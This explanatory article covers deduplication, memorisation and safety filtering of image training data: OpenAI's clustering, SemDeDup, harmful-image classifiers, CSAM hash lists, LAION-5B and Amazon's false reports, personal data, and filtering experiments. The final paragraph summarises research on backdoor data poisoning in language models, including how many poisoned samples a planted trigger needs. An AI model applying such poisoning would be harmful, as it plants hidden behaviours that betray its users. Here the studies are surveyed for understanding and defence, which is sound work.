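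OpenAI therefore first sorted the pictures into groups of similar-looking images, then searched for duplicates only within each group. With 1,024 groups of equal size, each image has about 390,000 possible partners instead of 400 million, which reduces the total by a factor of 1,024, to about 156 trillion comparisons. The sorting adds only about 0.4 trillion comparisons per pass (400 million images × 1,024 groups).

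This method misses duplicates that end up in different clusters. On a small subset of the data, it found 85% of all duplicate pairs. OpenAI then clustered five different random samples of the dataset, which puts the cluster boundaries in different places, and looked for each image's duplicates in all five of its clusters. This found 97% of the pairs, with about 205 times fewer comparisons than a full search.

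Five independent searches would have done much better. If each had a 15% chance of missing any given pair, the chance that all five missed it would be

0.15⁵ ≈ 0.00008

and OpenAI would have found about 99.99% of the pairs. The 3% it actually missed is about 400 times more than that. The searches must therefore tend to miss the same pairs, assuming that each of the five clusterings also had 1,024 clusters, which OpenAI does not specify. This is what one would expect. Two almost identical images fall into the same cluster nearly wherever the boundaries are, while a heavily altered copy lies further from its original and is easier to separate. The duplicates that survive are therefore probably the more altered ones, and further clusterings would help less than the formula suggests.

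*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) makes the same trade-off with smaller clusters. It sorts SSCD embeddings into 16,000 clusters and removes about 20% of the images. It describes only one clustering, so duplicates that land in different clusters stay in the data.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's dataset. The company worried that this would hurt the model, since pictures of one clock at different hours might help it learn to tell the time. It trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version, and human raters slightly preferred the model trained on less data. When OpenAI repeated the 50,000-prompt search, it found no reproduced images, even when it compared each output with the whole training set.

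The drop from a few hundred copies to none is strong evidence that removing duplicates reduces copying, because the prompts were of the same kind and the second search was more thorough. But finding no copies among 50,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000 (at 95% confidence), and a popular generator can produce millions of images.

### Why repetition leads to memorisation

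When a diffusion model trains, a program adds noise to an image, and the network estimates what the original looked like. Training penalises the squared error, which is smallest when the estimate is an average of all the training images that could lie behind the noisy picture, weighted by their probability. For a perfect learner, the weight of image i is proportional to

mᵢ · exp(−‖y − √a · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

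Here xᵢ is image i, y is the noisy image, and a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise). mᵢ is the number of copies of image i among the training images with the given caption.

Generation starts from almost pure noise, where the exponential term is nearly the same for every image, so an image's weight depends on how many copies of it there are. If 99 of the 100 images with a given caption are the same photograph, that photograph makes up 99% of the first estimate, and the following steps bring the generated image closer to it.

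A perfect learner would reproduce even images that occur only once, because as the noise disappears, a single training image gets nearly all the weight. In practice, the network's limited capacity is the main thing preventing this. Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and trained on 160 million images, far too many to store in detail. An image with 100 copies contributes 100 times as much to the total error as an image with one, so fitting it closely reduces the error much more.

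*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) showed that Stable Diffusion copies some of its training images. To search for more such copies, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images. The model normally produces a different picture every time, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its pictures were nearly identical. They found near-copies of 109 training images among the 175 million pictures. Most of these (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person.

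The model mostly reproduced images with at least 100 copies in the data. The team acknowledges that this result overstates the role of repetition, because they had looked only at heavily duplicated images. They therefore also tested whether models would reproduce the most unusual images, those least like their neighbours in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 they tried. Imagen, a larger generator that Google had not released, reproduced 3 out of 500, each of which occurred only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute this difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Deduplication therefore cannot guarantee that a large enough model won't copy a particular photograph.

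The same team ran a controlled test of deduplication on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, the model reproduced 986 training images instead of 1,280, a 23% drop. They expected a larger effect on web-scale data, where they had seen a much stronger link between repetition and copying.

Results for text-only models point the same way. *Merlin* (2026) summarises research in which removing exact repeats reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. In another study it covers, slightly altered copies contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. If image models behave similarly, removing only identical files leaves much of the memorisation risk.

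### Do deduplicated models still copy?

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 deduplicated its training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used SSCD to find clusters of duplicates among 8 million LAION images, and version 2.1 reproduced almost none of these. But when the team scanned a larger part of the dataset, they still found images that the model had copied, and they concluded that the number of copies of an image is a poor predictor of whether the model will reproduce it. They also found that very specific captions make copying more likely, because a caption that fits only one picture can lead the model to reproduce that picture.

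In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) doubt that deduplication was the main reason for the improvement. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every short prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker, so the image network receives dozens of nearly identical summaries of the prompt. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder, which pads with a neutral filler.

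Kim and No tested 458 prompts that make version 1.4 reproduce a training image. They replaced the padding with exclamation marks, without retraining the model. The average SSCD similarity between the new images and the original outputs was 0.14, far below their threshold of 0.5 for a copy.

This shows that the padding helps bring out memorised images in version 1.4. Deduplication may still have reduced memorisation in version 2.1, but that version changed both the text encoder and the data. Separating the two effects would require training a model with the new encoder on the old data. Until someone does that, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is weaker evidence for deduplication than OpenAI's before-and-after comparison.

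Partial copies are harder to prevent. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", which reproduce a training image largely intact but change part of it, and these appeared even in systems trained on deduplicated data. Images like OpenAI's clock could cause them. With a strict threshold, each version of the clock may count as a different image and stay in the data, so the model trains on the same dial many times.

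There is little direct evidence about memorisation in newer image generators. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for it. Some recent research tries to suppress copies during image generation. For example, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method that steers the output away from the training image a memorised prompt would otherwise reproduce. Fine-tuning can create new copies whatever the developer did in pretraining. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, and *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work in which memorisation became stronger as that set grew.

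Vision-language models output text, so they might leak a name from a caption or a phone number from a photographed sign. A search for copied pictures would not detect that. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses memorisation in these models, but there still seems to be no controlled comparison of such models trained with and without deduplicated data.

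### SemDeDup

OpenAI removed duplicates to try to stop its model from copying training data. Abbas and colleagues at Meta developed SemDeDup mainly to make training cheaper, and it also removes looser matches. SemDeDup has four steps.

1. Compute a CLIP embedding for each image.
2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its members. Abbas and colleagues used 50,000 clusters for LAION.
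3. Compare all pairs within each cluster, and count two images u and v as duplicates if cos(u, v) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

For 440 million images, clustering reduced the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to 4.6 trillion. The whole procedure took about 1% of the computing time needed to train a CLIP model on the data.

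Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold ε to reach a target dataset size, not to fit a definition of a duplicate. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolated between them. They kept 80% of the images with ε at 0.00095, 63% at 0.07, and half at 0.124. The smallest values match images that look identical. Slightly larger values also match crops and recoloured versions, and the largest also match different photographs of similar things.

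A CLIP model trained on the deduplicated half of the data reached 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% for a model trained on all the data for twice as long. When the team trained the first model for longer, but still 25% less than the full-data model, it reached 69.2%. Deleting images at random lowered accuracy much more than removing duplicates did. The choice of which image to keep from each group of duplicates made little difference.

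Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. With 63% of the data, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits but fell by 6.4 on a test of aerial scenes. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the trained models copied less of their training data, so their results support SemDeDup as a way to save computing time rather than as a privacy measure.

Developers have since applied the approach to video. For *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), Nvidia used 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of its training videos, keeping the highest-resolution version from each set of duplicates.

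### What deduplication can lose

Near-duplicate images can differ in useful ways, as in OpenAI's clock example, and even identical images can have different captions. Abbas and colleagues found that many duplicates in LAION were product photographs from several online shops, each with its own description. SemDeDup does not use captions to identify duplicates, so it deletes those descriptions along with the images.

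Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information is lost when only one record is kept from each group of duplicates. Across 50 groups, this meant deleting 187 records. In 70 to 141 of those deletions, the deleted caption contained a correct fact missing from the remaining caption. The range is wide because the team used two AI models to judge the captions and counted their verdicts both strictly and leniently. The team's own method keeps extra records when their captions add facts. It deleted only 28 records, and 5 to 15 of those deletions lost a fact, compared with about 10 to 21 expected from 28 random deletions. Recaptioning would not usually restore lost names or dates.

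The choice of which copy to keep can also shift the balance between groups of people, and *FairDeDup* modifies SemDeDup to reduce this.

Chains of matches can do more damage than any single wrong match. If A matches B and B matches C, many programs put all three into one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. In one of Liu, Wang and colleagues' examples, a photograph of people playing frisbee had a caption about a giraffe. Its image matched another copy of the frisbee photograph and its caption matched a photograph of a giraffe, so it linked the two scenes.

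The program behind that error compared both images and captions. It had made no false matches among 9,494 labelled test pairs, but when it chained matches into groups, it joined 7.7 million pairs of records that did not belong together. One group contained 33,362 of the benchmark's 50,000 records, so keeping one record per group would have deleted most of the benchmark. Limiting groups to five records reduced the false pairs to 385. Matching by SSCD alone caused no comparable problem on the same images, so the risk seems to come mainly from comparing captions as well.

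### Recaptioning and generated data

Recaptioning does not remove duplicate images, but it may change how easily a model memorises them. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a training method that uses several versions of each image's prompt and picks one at each step. In experiments on a small LAION subset, this reduced copying in three diffusion models. Many developers already alternate between captions for other reasons, so they may already get some of this protection. However, the extra detail in synthetic captions may tie each caption more closely to a single image, making that image easier to reproduce. It's not clear which effect is stronger at full scale.

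Generated prompts need their own deduplication because language models reuse phrasing. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of generated and real images, compared prompts by their sentence embeddings and treated those with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. It rejected the usual method of counting shared word sequences because that would delete prompts that follow one template but differ in an important detail. It searched for duplicates within 128 groups first, then across them, which addresses the boundary problem that OpenAI met.

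More varied prompts produce more varied images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested generated images as training data for image recognition. With several generators, the images were less useful when many of them came from few prompts. Detailed captions made the images more diverse and realistic. Newer generators also tended to put the main object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background.

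Copy detectors probably miss much of this sameness, because pictures can share a layout and a style without being copies. Aubin and colleagues collected roughly 14.3 million generated images, and about 13.8 million remained after all their filters, so deduplication removed at most 3 or 4%. Yet when they trained a small generator only on generated images, the diversity of its output fell from 0.59 to 0.47 on their measure.

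Generated images can also bring back material that deduplication was meant to protect. If a generator has memorised someone's photograph, it can put a near-copy into the next model's training data. A copy detector will match that near-copy to the original only if the original is also in the new dataset. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that synthetic data protect privacy.

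## How do filters find harmful images and captions?

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of each picture in the data, harmful or not. To find the harmful ones, developers search for words and web addresses on blocklists and for known illegal files, and they train models to estimate whether an image is harmful. These methods miss different harmful content, so developers usually combine several.

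### Lists of words and web addresses

The simplest filters search captions or web addresses for entries on a list. They need very little computing time, and anyone can read the list to see why a pair was dropped. But they miss harmful images with innocent captions, and they flag harmless pairs that use a listed word in another sense.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* shows how many false alarms a word search can produce. The study examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs that Gadre and colleagues published with DataComp. The researchers used a program to read the text inside the images, then searched that text for "resume", "cover letter" and similar terms. Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, only 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake, a precision of 22%.

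A list of web addresses can exclude everything from a known pornographic site without anyone opening an image, but it works badly for sites where anyone can post. Of the 168 résumés traced to real people with a public online presence, 134 came from image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Blocking those servers would also remove a huge number of harmless pictures.

### How OpenAI trained its image classifiers

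An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, so it doesn't need a caption. OpenAI trained classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content before it trained DALL·E 2.

OpenAI first wrote a specification of what belonged in each category, then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. A classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next. Labelling random images would correct the mistakes slowly, because most pictures in a collection of hundreds of millions are easy to classify.

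To reduce false alarms, OpenAI had people label images that the classifier had flagged. It set the classifier's threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall, so most of the flagged images were harmless. Training on the new labels helped the classifier distinguish these harmless images from harmful ones, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing images. But this method cannot find harmful images that the classifier fails to flag.

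To find harmful images that its classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest. For harmful images that were repeatedly classified as harmless, OpenAI searched the unlabelled collection for the most similar images and had people label the results. If the classifier kept missing wounds in black-and-white photographs, for example, the search would find more black-and-white photographs, some with wounds and some without.

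Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers on the whole dataset with a low threshold, to favour recall. As a result, it removed 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI does not report the classifiers' recall. The search for missed images also starts from harmful images that people have already labelled, so a kind of violence absent from the early examples could go undetected throughout.

### Classifiers on CLIP embeddings

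Developers can save work by training a small classifier on CLIP embeddings instead of on the images themselves. In the simplest version, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b)))

where u is the image's embedding, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. Training finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates harmful images from harmless ones. Many pipelines have already computed the embeddings for quality filtering, so scoring billions of images adds little cost. LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-5B, published a detector of this type for sexual content. Its score is known as p_unsafe.

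A detector trained for one kind of harm may be useless for another. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran existing detectors on collections of harmful images. The table gives some of their results as percentages. LAION's detector and Q16 use CLIP, and the next two are ordinary image classifiers. SafeVision is the team's own model.

| Detector | Sexual images | Violence | Weapons | Self-harm | Cigarettes |
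|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 85 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Q16 | 7 | 64 | 67 | 77 | 52 |
| NudeNet | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence-Detection | 0 | 84 | 43 | 9 | 0 |
| SafeVision | 97 | 88 | 97 | 82 | 97 |

The team calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably closer to recall. A detector that called every image safe would score above zero if the collections contained any harmless images, so the zeros suggest that they contained none. The table therefore does not measure false alarms. NudeNet is a nudity detector, so ignoring guns is not a flaw in it. But a dataset "filtered for safety" with LAION's detector alone has been filtered only for sexual content and still contains nearly all of its images of weapons and cigarettes.

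### Models that judge an image against a written policy

A classifier's training labels fix its definition of harm. If a developer later decides to allow medical nudity, someone has to relabel images and retrain the classifier. A vision-language model can instead take the definition as text, along with the image.

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *LlavaGuard*, using 4,571 labelled samples. Its default policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons or drugs, and self-harm, and lists what is forbidden and allowed in each. The model returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a category and a written reason. To make it follow the policy instead of memorising which pictures are bad, the team reused unsafe images with a policy changed to permit their category, and switched the correct answer to "safe".

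On 824 test images, the larger version of LlavaGuard reached a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0%. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, had a recall of 56%. Meta's LlamaGuard 3, which was designed to moderate conversations, caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images.

The team then ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. It assigned 105,000 of them to one of the nine categories but classified only 20,000 as violating the policy. ImageNet has classes for rifles and tanks, so 36,000 images fell under weapons or drugs, and LlavaGuard classified 11,000 of these as violations. Q16 had flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet images, and Helff and colleagues found on inspection that Q16 did not separate acceptable pictures of weapons from unacceptable ones.

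LlavaGuard may work less well when harmful content is defined differently from its own policy. When Xu and colleagues tested a larger, 34-billion-parameter version, it recognised none of the images in their weapons and self-harm collections. LlavaGuard's policy covers both categories, so their explanation that the model generalises poorly to unseen categories is doubtful. The policy also permits some pictures of weapons, so part of the failure may be due to different definitions of harm.

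SafeVision also takes a policy as input, and users can add a category by writing a description and a few examples. On eight new categories, such as gambling and cults, it did about as well as GPT-4o and took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for GPT-4o. Its score of 92% on the team's main test set probably overstates its performance, because the team kept only the harmful images that four vision-language models all recognised, which would tend to exclude the hardest cases. Each team also found that its own model performed best, mostly on tests the team had designed itself.

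The computing time that such models need limits their use on raw web data. The small version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a common data-centre processor. At that speed, the 16.8 billion images that Gadre and colleagues downloaded would take 40 years on one processor, or about two weeks on a thousand. A developer can reduce this time by running faster filters first.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

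Even an accurate classifier has low precision when the harm is rare. If a share h of the images is harmful, and the classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless images, then

precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

The table shows this for a billion images and a very good classifier that catches 99% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Harmful images | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
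|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 million | 100,000 | 9.9 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 990 | 10 | 10 million | 0.01% |

Every row uses the same classifier. The number of harmful images shrinks across the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because almost all the images are harmless in every row.

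LlavaGuard's precision of 88% won't carry over to web data, because it was measured on a test set in which harmful images are common. Its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 9.7% of the harmless test images. If 1 in 1,000 web images were harmful and this rate held, its precision would be 0.9%. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the harmless test images were chosen from sensitive subjects. In ImageNet, LlavaGuard flagged only 1.5% of all images, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.5% of the harmless ones. With that false-alarm rate and the same share of harmful images, its precision would be about 6%.

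How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged images. Deleting them removes 1% of the dataset in the example above, which is a small loss, although it may affect some groups of people more than others. If someone has to review every flagged image or report it to the police, ten million false alarms are unmanageable.

### Lists of known illegal images

CSAM is rare in web datasets and illegal to possess, so most developers cannot collect examples to train a classifier. They use lists of hashes instead. A hash lets a developer recognise a known file without looking at it, and even without downloading it if someone has already computed the hash.

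In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of child sexual abuse material from companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. By the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

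Lists of known harmful files work because the same ones circulate for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Companies reported 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were distinct.

But a hash list covers only files that someone has already found, reported and reviewed, so it misses new photographs and newly generated images. If the hashes are exact, it also misses re-saved copies. A dataset with no matches can therefore still contain CSAM.

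### LAION-5B

The best-known example is LAION-5B. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported links to suspected CSAM in the dataset. Published counts differ because they measure different things. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) gives more than 3,200 suspected images. *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the summary from Thiel's institute, the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports hundreds of known images. LAION (2024) cites 1,008 links that still worked and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM".

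LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Between those dates, it obtained about 16.2 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and another 3,114 from Thiel. LAION already had exact hashes of the dataset's images, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind the links. It compared the two sets of hashes, so nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link.

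The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British list matched 18, and Thiel's hashes matched 1,714. Some links matched more than one source, so LAION removed 2,236 in total, about one in every 2.6 million.

LAION calls this an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is fair for material on the lists, but LAION also says the number refutes claims of many thousands of such links, which does not follow. The British and Canadian lists, two of the world's main ones with 16 million hashes between them, account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links LAION eventually removed. At least 1,089, almost half, matched only Thiel's hashes. Re-saved copies may explain part of this. Nobody knows how many more links another investigation like Thiel's would find.

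LAION's classifier had recognised the overwhelming majority of the matched images as sexual content, with p_unsafe scores above 0.99. They stayed in the dataset because Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues had mostly tagged such images instead of deleting them. The classifier does not estimate age, which is hard to do reliably, so it could not separate these images from the far more numerous pictures of adults.

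The new release therefore adds broader filters. The main version drops pairs with a p_unsafe above 0.95 if the text also contains suspicious keywords, which child-protection organisations helped to choose. This removed about 65 million pairs. LAION says that 0.95 was the lowest score among the matches, but 92 samples in its log scored lower. The filter would have missed them if their hashes had not been known. A stricter version drops all pairs above 0.45, about 176 million.

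These large removals also protect the list. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new release and delete the links that were removed, but the comparison doesn't single out the 2,236 links because they are hidden among tens of millions of others. LAION concludes that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that developers also obtain hash lists.

### Amazon's million reports

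Hash matching can also produce huge numbers of false alarms. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of public items intended for training its models. It flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible CSAM, removed them all and reported them to NCMEC.

Early coverage misread these reports twice. When the figures for the first half of the year were released in July 2025, news stories treated them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found the items in training data and that none were AI-generated. Many readers then assumed that all of them were real CSAM. Headlines encouraged this assumption, including The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, though both articles quoted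 Amazon's warning that its scanning threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* also described every report as known CSAM at first, but Pfefferkorn added a correction on 30 January.

Amazon (2026) later disclosed in an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the items. It retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.60%.

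The 99.60% figure covers only flagged items, so the scan's precision was 0.4%. The scan examined "billions" of items, which implies at least two billion, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,800 of them. The figure also excludes Amazon's other 22,124 reports that year, most of which came from its photo-storage service. The 99.97% figure in the Bloomberg story is the share of reports that came from non-proprietary training data. None of these figures measures how much CSAM the scan missed.

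A loose threshold can easily cause so many errors. An exact hash would almost never match the wrong file, so Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes and accepted approximate matches. The company has not published its method, but a simple model shows the effect. Suppose that a developer compares N images with a list of L hashes, each 64 bits long, and accepts any pair that differs in at most d bits. If the bits were random, the expected number of false matches would be

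N · L · [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, d)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 64 bits. With two billion images and 12.1 million hashes, this gives about 0.001 false matches for d = 0, about 900 for d = 4, and about 920,000 for d = 7. Real hashes are not random, since many pictures share the same broad pattern of light and dark, so the true numbers would be higher.

Deleting images at Amazon's threshold removed only about a million harmless items out of billions, but using the same threshold for reporting was a serious mistake. The reports contained neither the files nor their sources, and an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with them. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed items and says that it has changed its detection pipeline.

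NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon that said they had found CSAM in training data. These are reports rather than confirmed cases, so they can't be compared directly with Amazon's 4,376.

### Personal data

Filters for personal data mainly look for names, faces, and text patterns such as card numbers. The CommonPool study tested tools for each.

For text, the researchers used Presidio, a Microsoft program that combines fixed patterns with a model that recognises names. In the 12.8 million pairs they examined, it flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of its detections were wrong (it mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, for example), so the researchers counted only what they had checked by eye. They confirmed credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security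 numbers. They also found 168 résumés of real people, from which they estimate that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000. This is a minimum, because they searched mainly in English and could not confirm everyone's identity.

To find faces, Gadre and colleagues had used SCRFD, a free detector that found 91% of faces in their own test. The researchers ran a commercial detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real people, 357 showed drawings, and 234 had no face. Extrapolating to all of CommonPool gives between 100 and 119 million images with real faces that the download tool does not blur. Most of these faces cover less than 400 pixels and would be hard to recognise. Others are clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

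Image files can also contain personal data in their metadata. Cameras often store the time and place of a photograph there, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this information. About 102,000 of the images examined had a location tag, and in a sample of these, 28.6% had precise coordinates. At that rate, the full dataset would have precise locations for roughly 29 million photographs. A filter that examines only pixels and captions would miss these tags, although they are easy to delete.

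### Harm that lies in the combination

Some pairs are harmful only because of what the image and caption reveal together. One pair in CommonPool discloses an identifiable child's medical information by combining a photograph of the child unconscious in a hospital bed with a caption that gives the child's full name and medical condition. An image classifier might well pass the photograph, since hospital scenes are common and usually harmless. A name filter would find the child's name, but it also finds names in more than a million other captions.

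The researchers also found 142 pairs that link a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The image shows a face in 139 of them, and the download tool would blur only 119 of those. Blurring the face leaves the name and the sensitive fact in the caption. One caption names a secondary-school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an interview, not for training AI models.

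Whether a caption is abusive can also depend on the image it accompanies. The caption "what a pig" is harmless under a picture of a farm animal but insulting under a portrait of a person.

Most filters can't detect an image and caption that are harmful only in combination, because they examine the two separately. OpenAI's classifiers for DALL·E 2 used only the image. LlavaGuard and SafeVision read the image and a written policy, but not the caption. Giving such a model the caption would be technically simple, but it would need training examples in which neither the image nor the caption is harmful alone. Recaptioning from the image alone would break up some of these pairs by dropping names that appeared in the original captions.

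### Video and sound

Developers can check a video by running an image detector on selected frames. At one frame per second, an hour of video yields 3,600 images, which the small LlavaGuard model can process in four and a half minutes. Sampling frames can miss a scene that falls between two of them or an action that is recognisable only from movement. Xu and colleagues cite SafeWatch, a 2024 model built to judge whole videos against a written policy. Hash lists also cover videos, and may be especially useful for them because the same videos often recur in reports to NCMEC.

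None of these image detectors analyses sound. A developer could transcribe the speech and run text filters on the transcript, but that would miss a scream, a gunshot or a threatening tone of voice.

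## How much does removing unsafe images change what a model generates?

Measuring a filter's effect requires at least two models that differ only in their training data. Few teams have made this comparison because pretraining is expensive. The most detailed results come from Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*. They removed every image that their classifier flagged as unsafe, 1.2% of the data. The model's unsafe output rate, the share of its generated images that a safety classifier flags as unsafe, fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. Filtering therefore prevented about a fifth of the unsafe output, and the rest had some other cause.

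### The experiment

Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.94 million captioned images generated by FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, which several team members had helped develop, labelled about 96,000 of them unsafe. The team made six more datasets by deleting unsafe images, duplicating them or drawing smaller random samples.

They trained the same text-to-image model on each dataset with identical settings, for 100,000 steps of 256 images. They then used each model to generate an image for each of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmless and 9,000 adversarial (designed to elicit unsafe images), and used LlavaGuard to judge the safety of the images.

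| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The counts of 412,000 and 829,000 include many copies of the same 96,000 images. Three other classifiers gave rates of 9.2% to 19.3% for the fully filtered model, but all three scored it as safer than the model trained on the original data.

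To check how much of the difference was due to chance, the team retrained both models with four more random seeds and generated several sets of images from each. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%. In the published results for each model, the first row and first column are identical, which looks like a copying error. Without them, the averages are 17.9% and 21.7%, so the gap is still about four points. Individual measurements of the fully filtered model still varied from 13.5% to 20.1%.

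The effect levels off as the unsafe share grows. The team describes this with the curve

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the unsafe share and q the unsafe output rate, both in percent. The curve approaches a ceiling of about 27%. It has four adjustable numbers, and the experiment covers only four different shares, so a good fit was almost guaranteed and the ceiling is a guess.

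### Share against count

The number of unsafe images in a dataset is the dataset's size multiplied by the share of its images that are unsafe. In most comparisons the number and the share rise together, so the team varied them separately.

The share of unsafe images in the training data affected the rate of unsafe outputs much more than the number of different unsafe images did. Cutting the dataset from 7.94 million images to 1 million while keeping the share at 1.2% reduced the number of unsafe images to an eighth, but the rate barely changed (20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that could be chance). Making the same cut but keeping all 96,000 unsafe images raised the rate from 20.6% to 26.2%. The dataset of 100,000 images is an exception, perhaps because it has too little variety to train a good model.

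A higher share of unsafe images also meant more repetitions of each one, which complicates the comparison. Every model processed 25.6 million images in training, counting repeats, so each of the 96,000 unsafe images came up about 3 times with the large dataset and about 26 times with the small one.

The team therefore trained another model with a 0.6% share of unsafe images for twice as long. Doubling the training raised its rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By then it had seen unsafe images about as often as the 1.2% model had after normal training, but the 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same 4,000 prompts. With a sample of that size, the 1.2-point gap between the two models could be chance. Stronger evidence is that the 0.6% model's rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% throughout the second half of training.

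If the effect depends on the share of unsafe images, a filter that removes a given fraction of them should work about as well on eight million images as on one million. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, called filtering "scale-invariant". The revision limits the claim to the sizes tested, which is wise because commercial datasets can be hundreds of times larger.

Text-only studies differ on whether the effect of unwanted examples depends on their number or their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the success of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off, depends on the number of poisoned samples, whatever their share. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which studied fine-tuning on harmful answers, the measure of harmful training followed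 the share of such answers and hardly changed when the dataset grew fourfold. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that both mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400, and changing the amount of clean data also changed the result.

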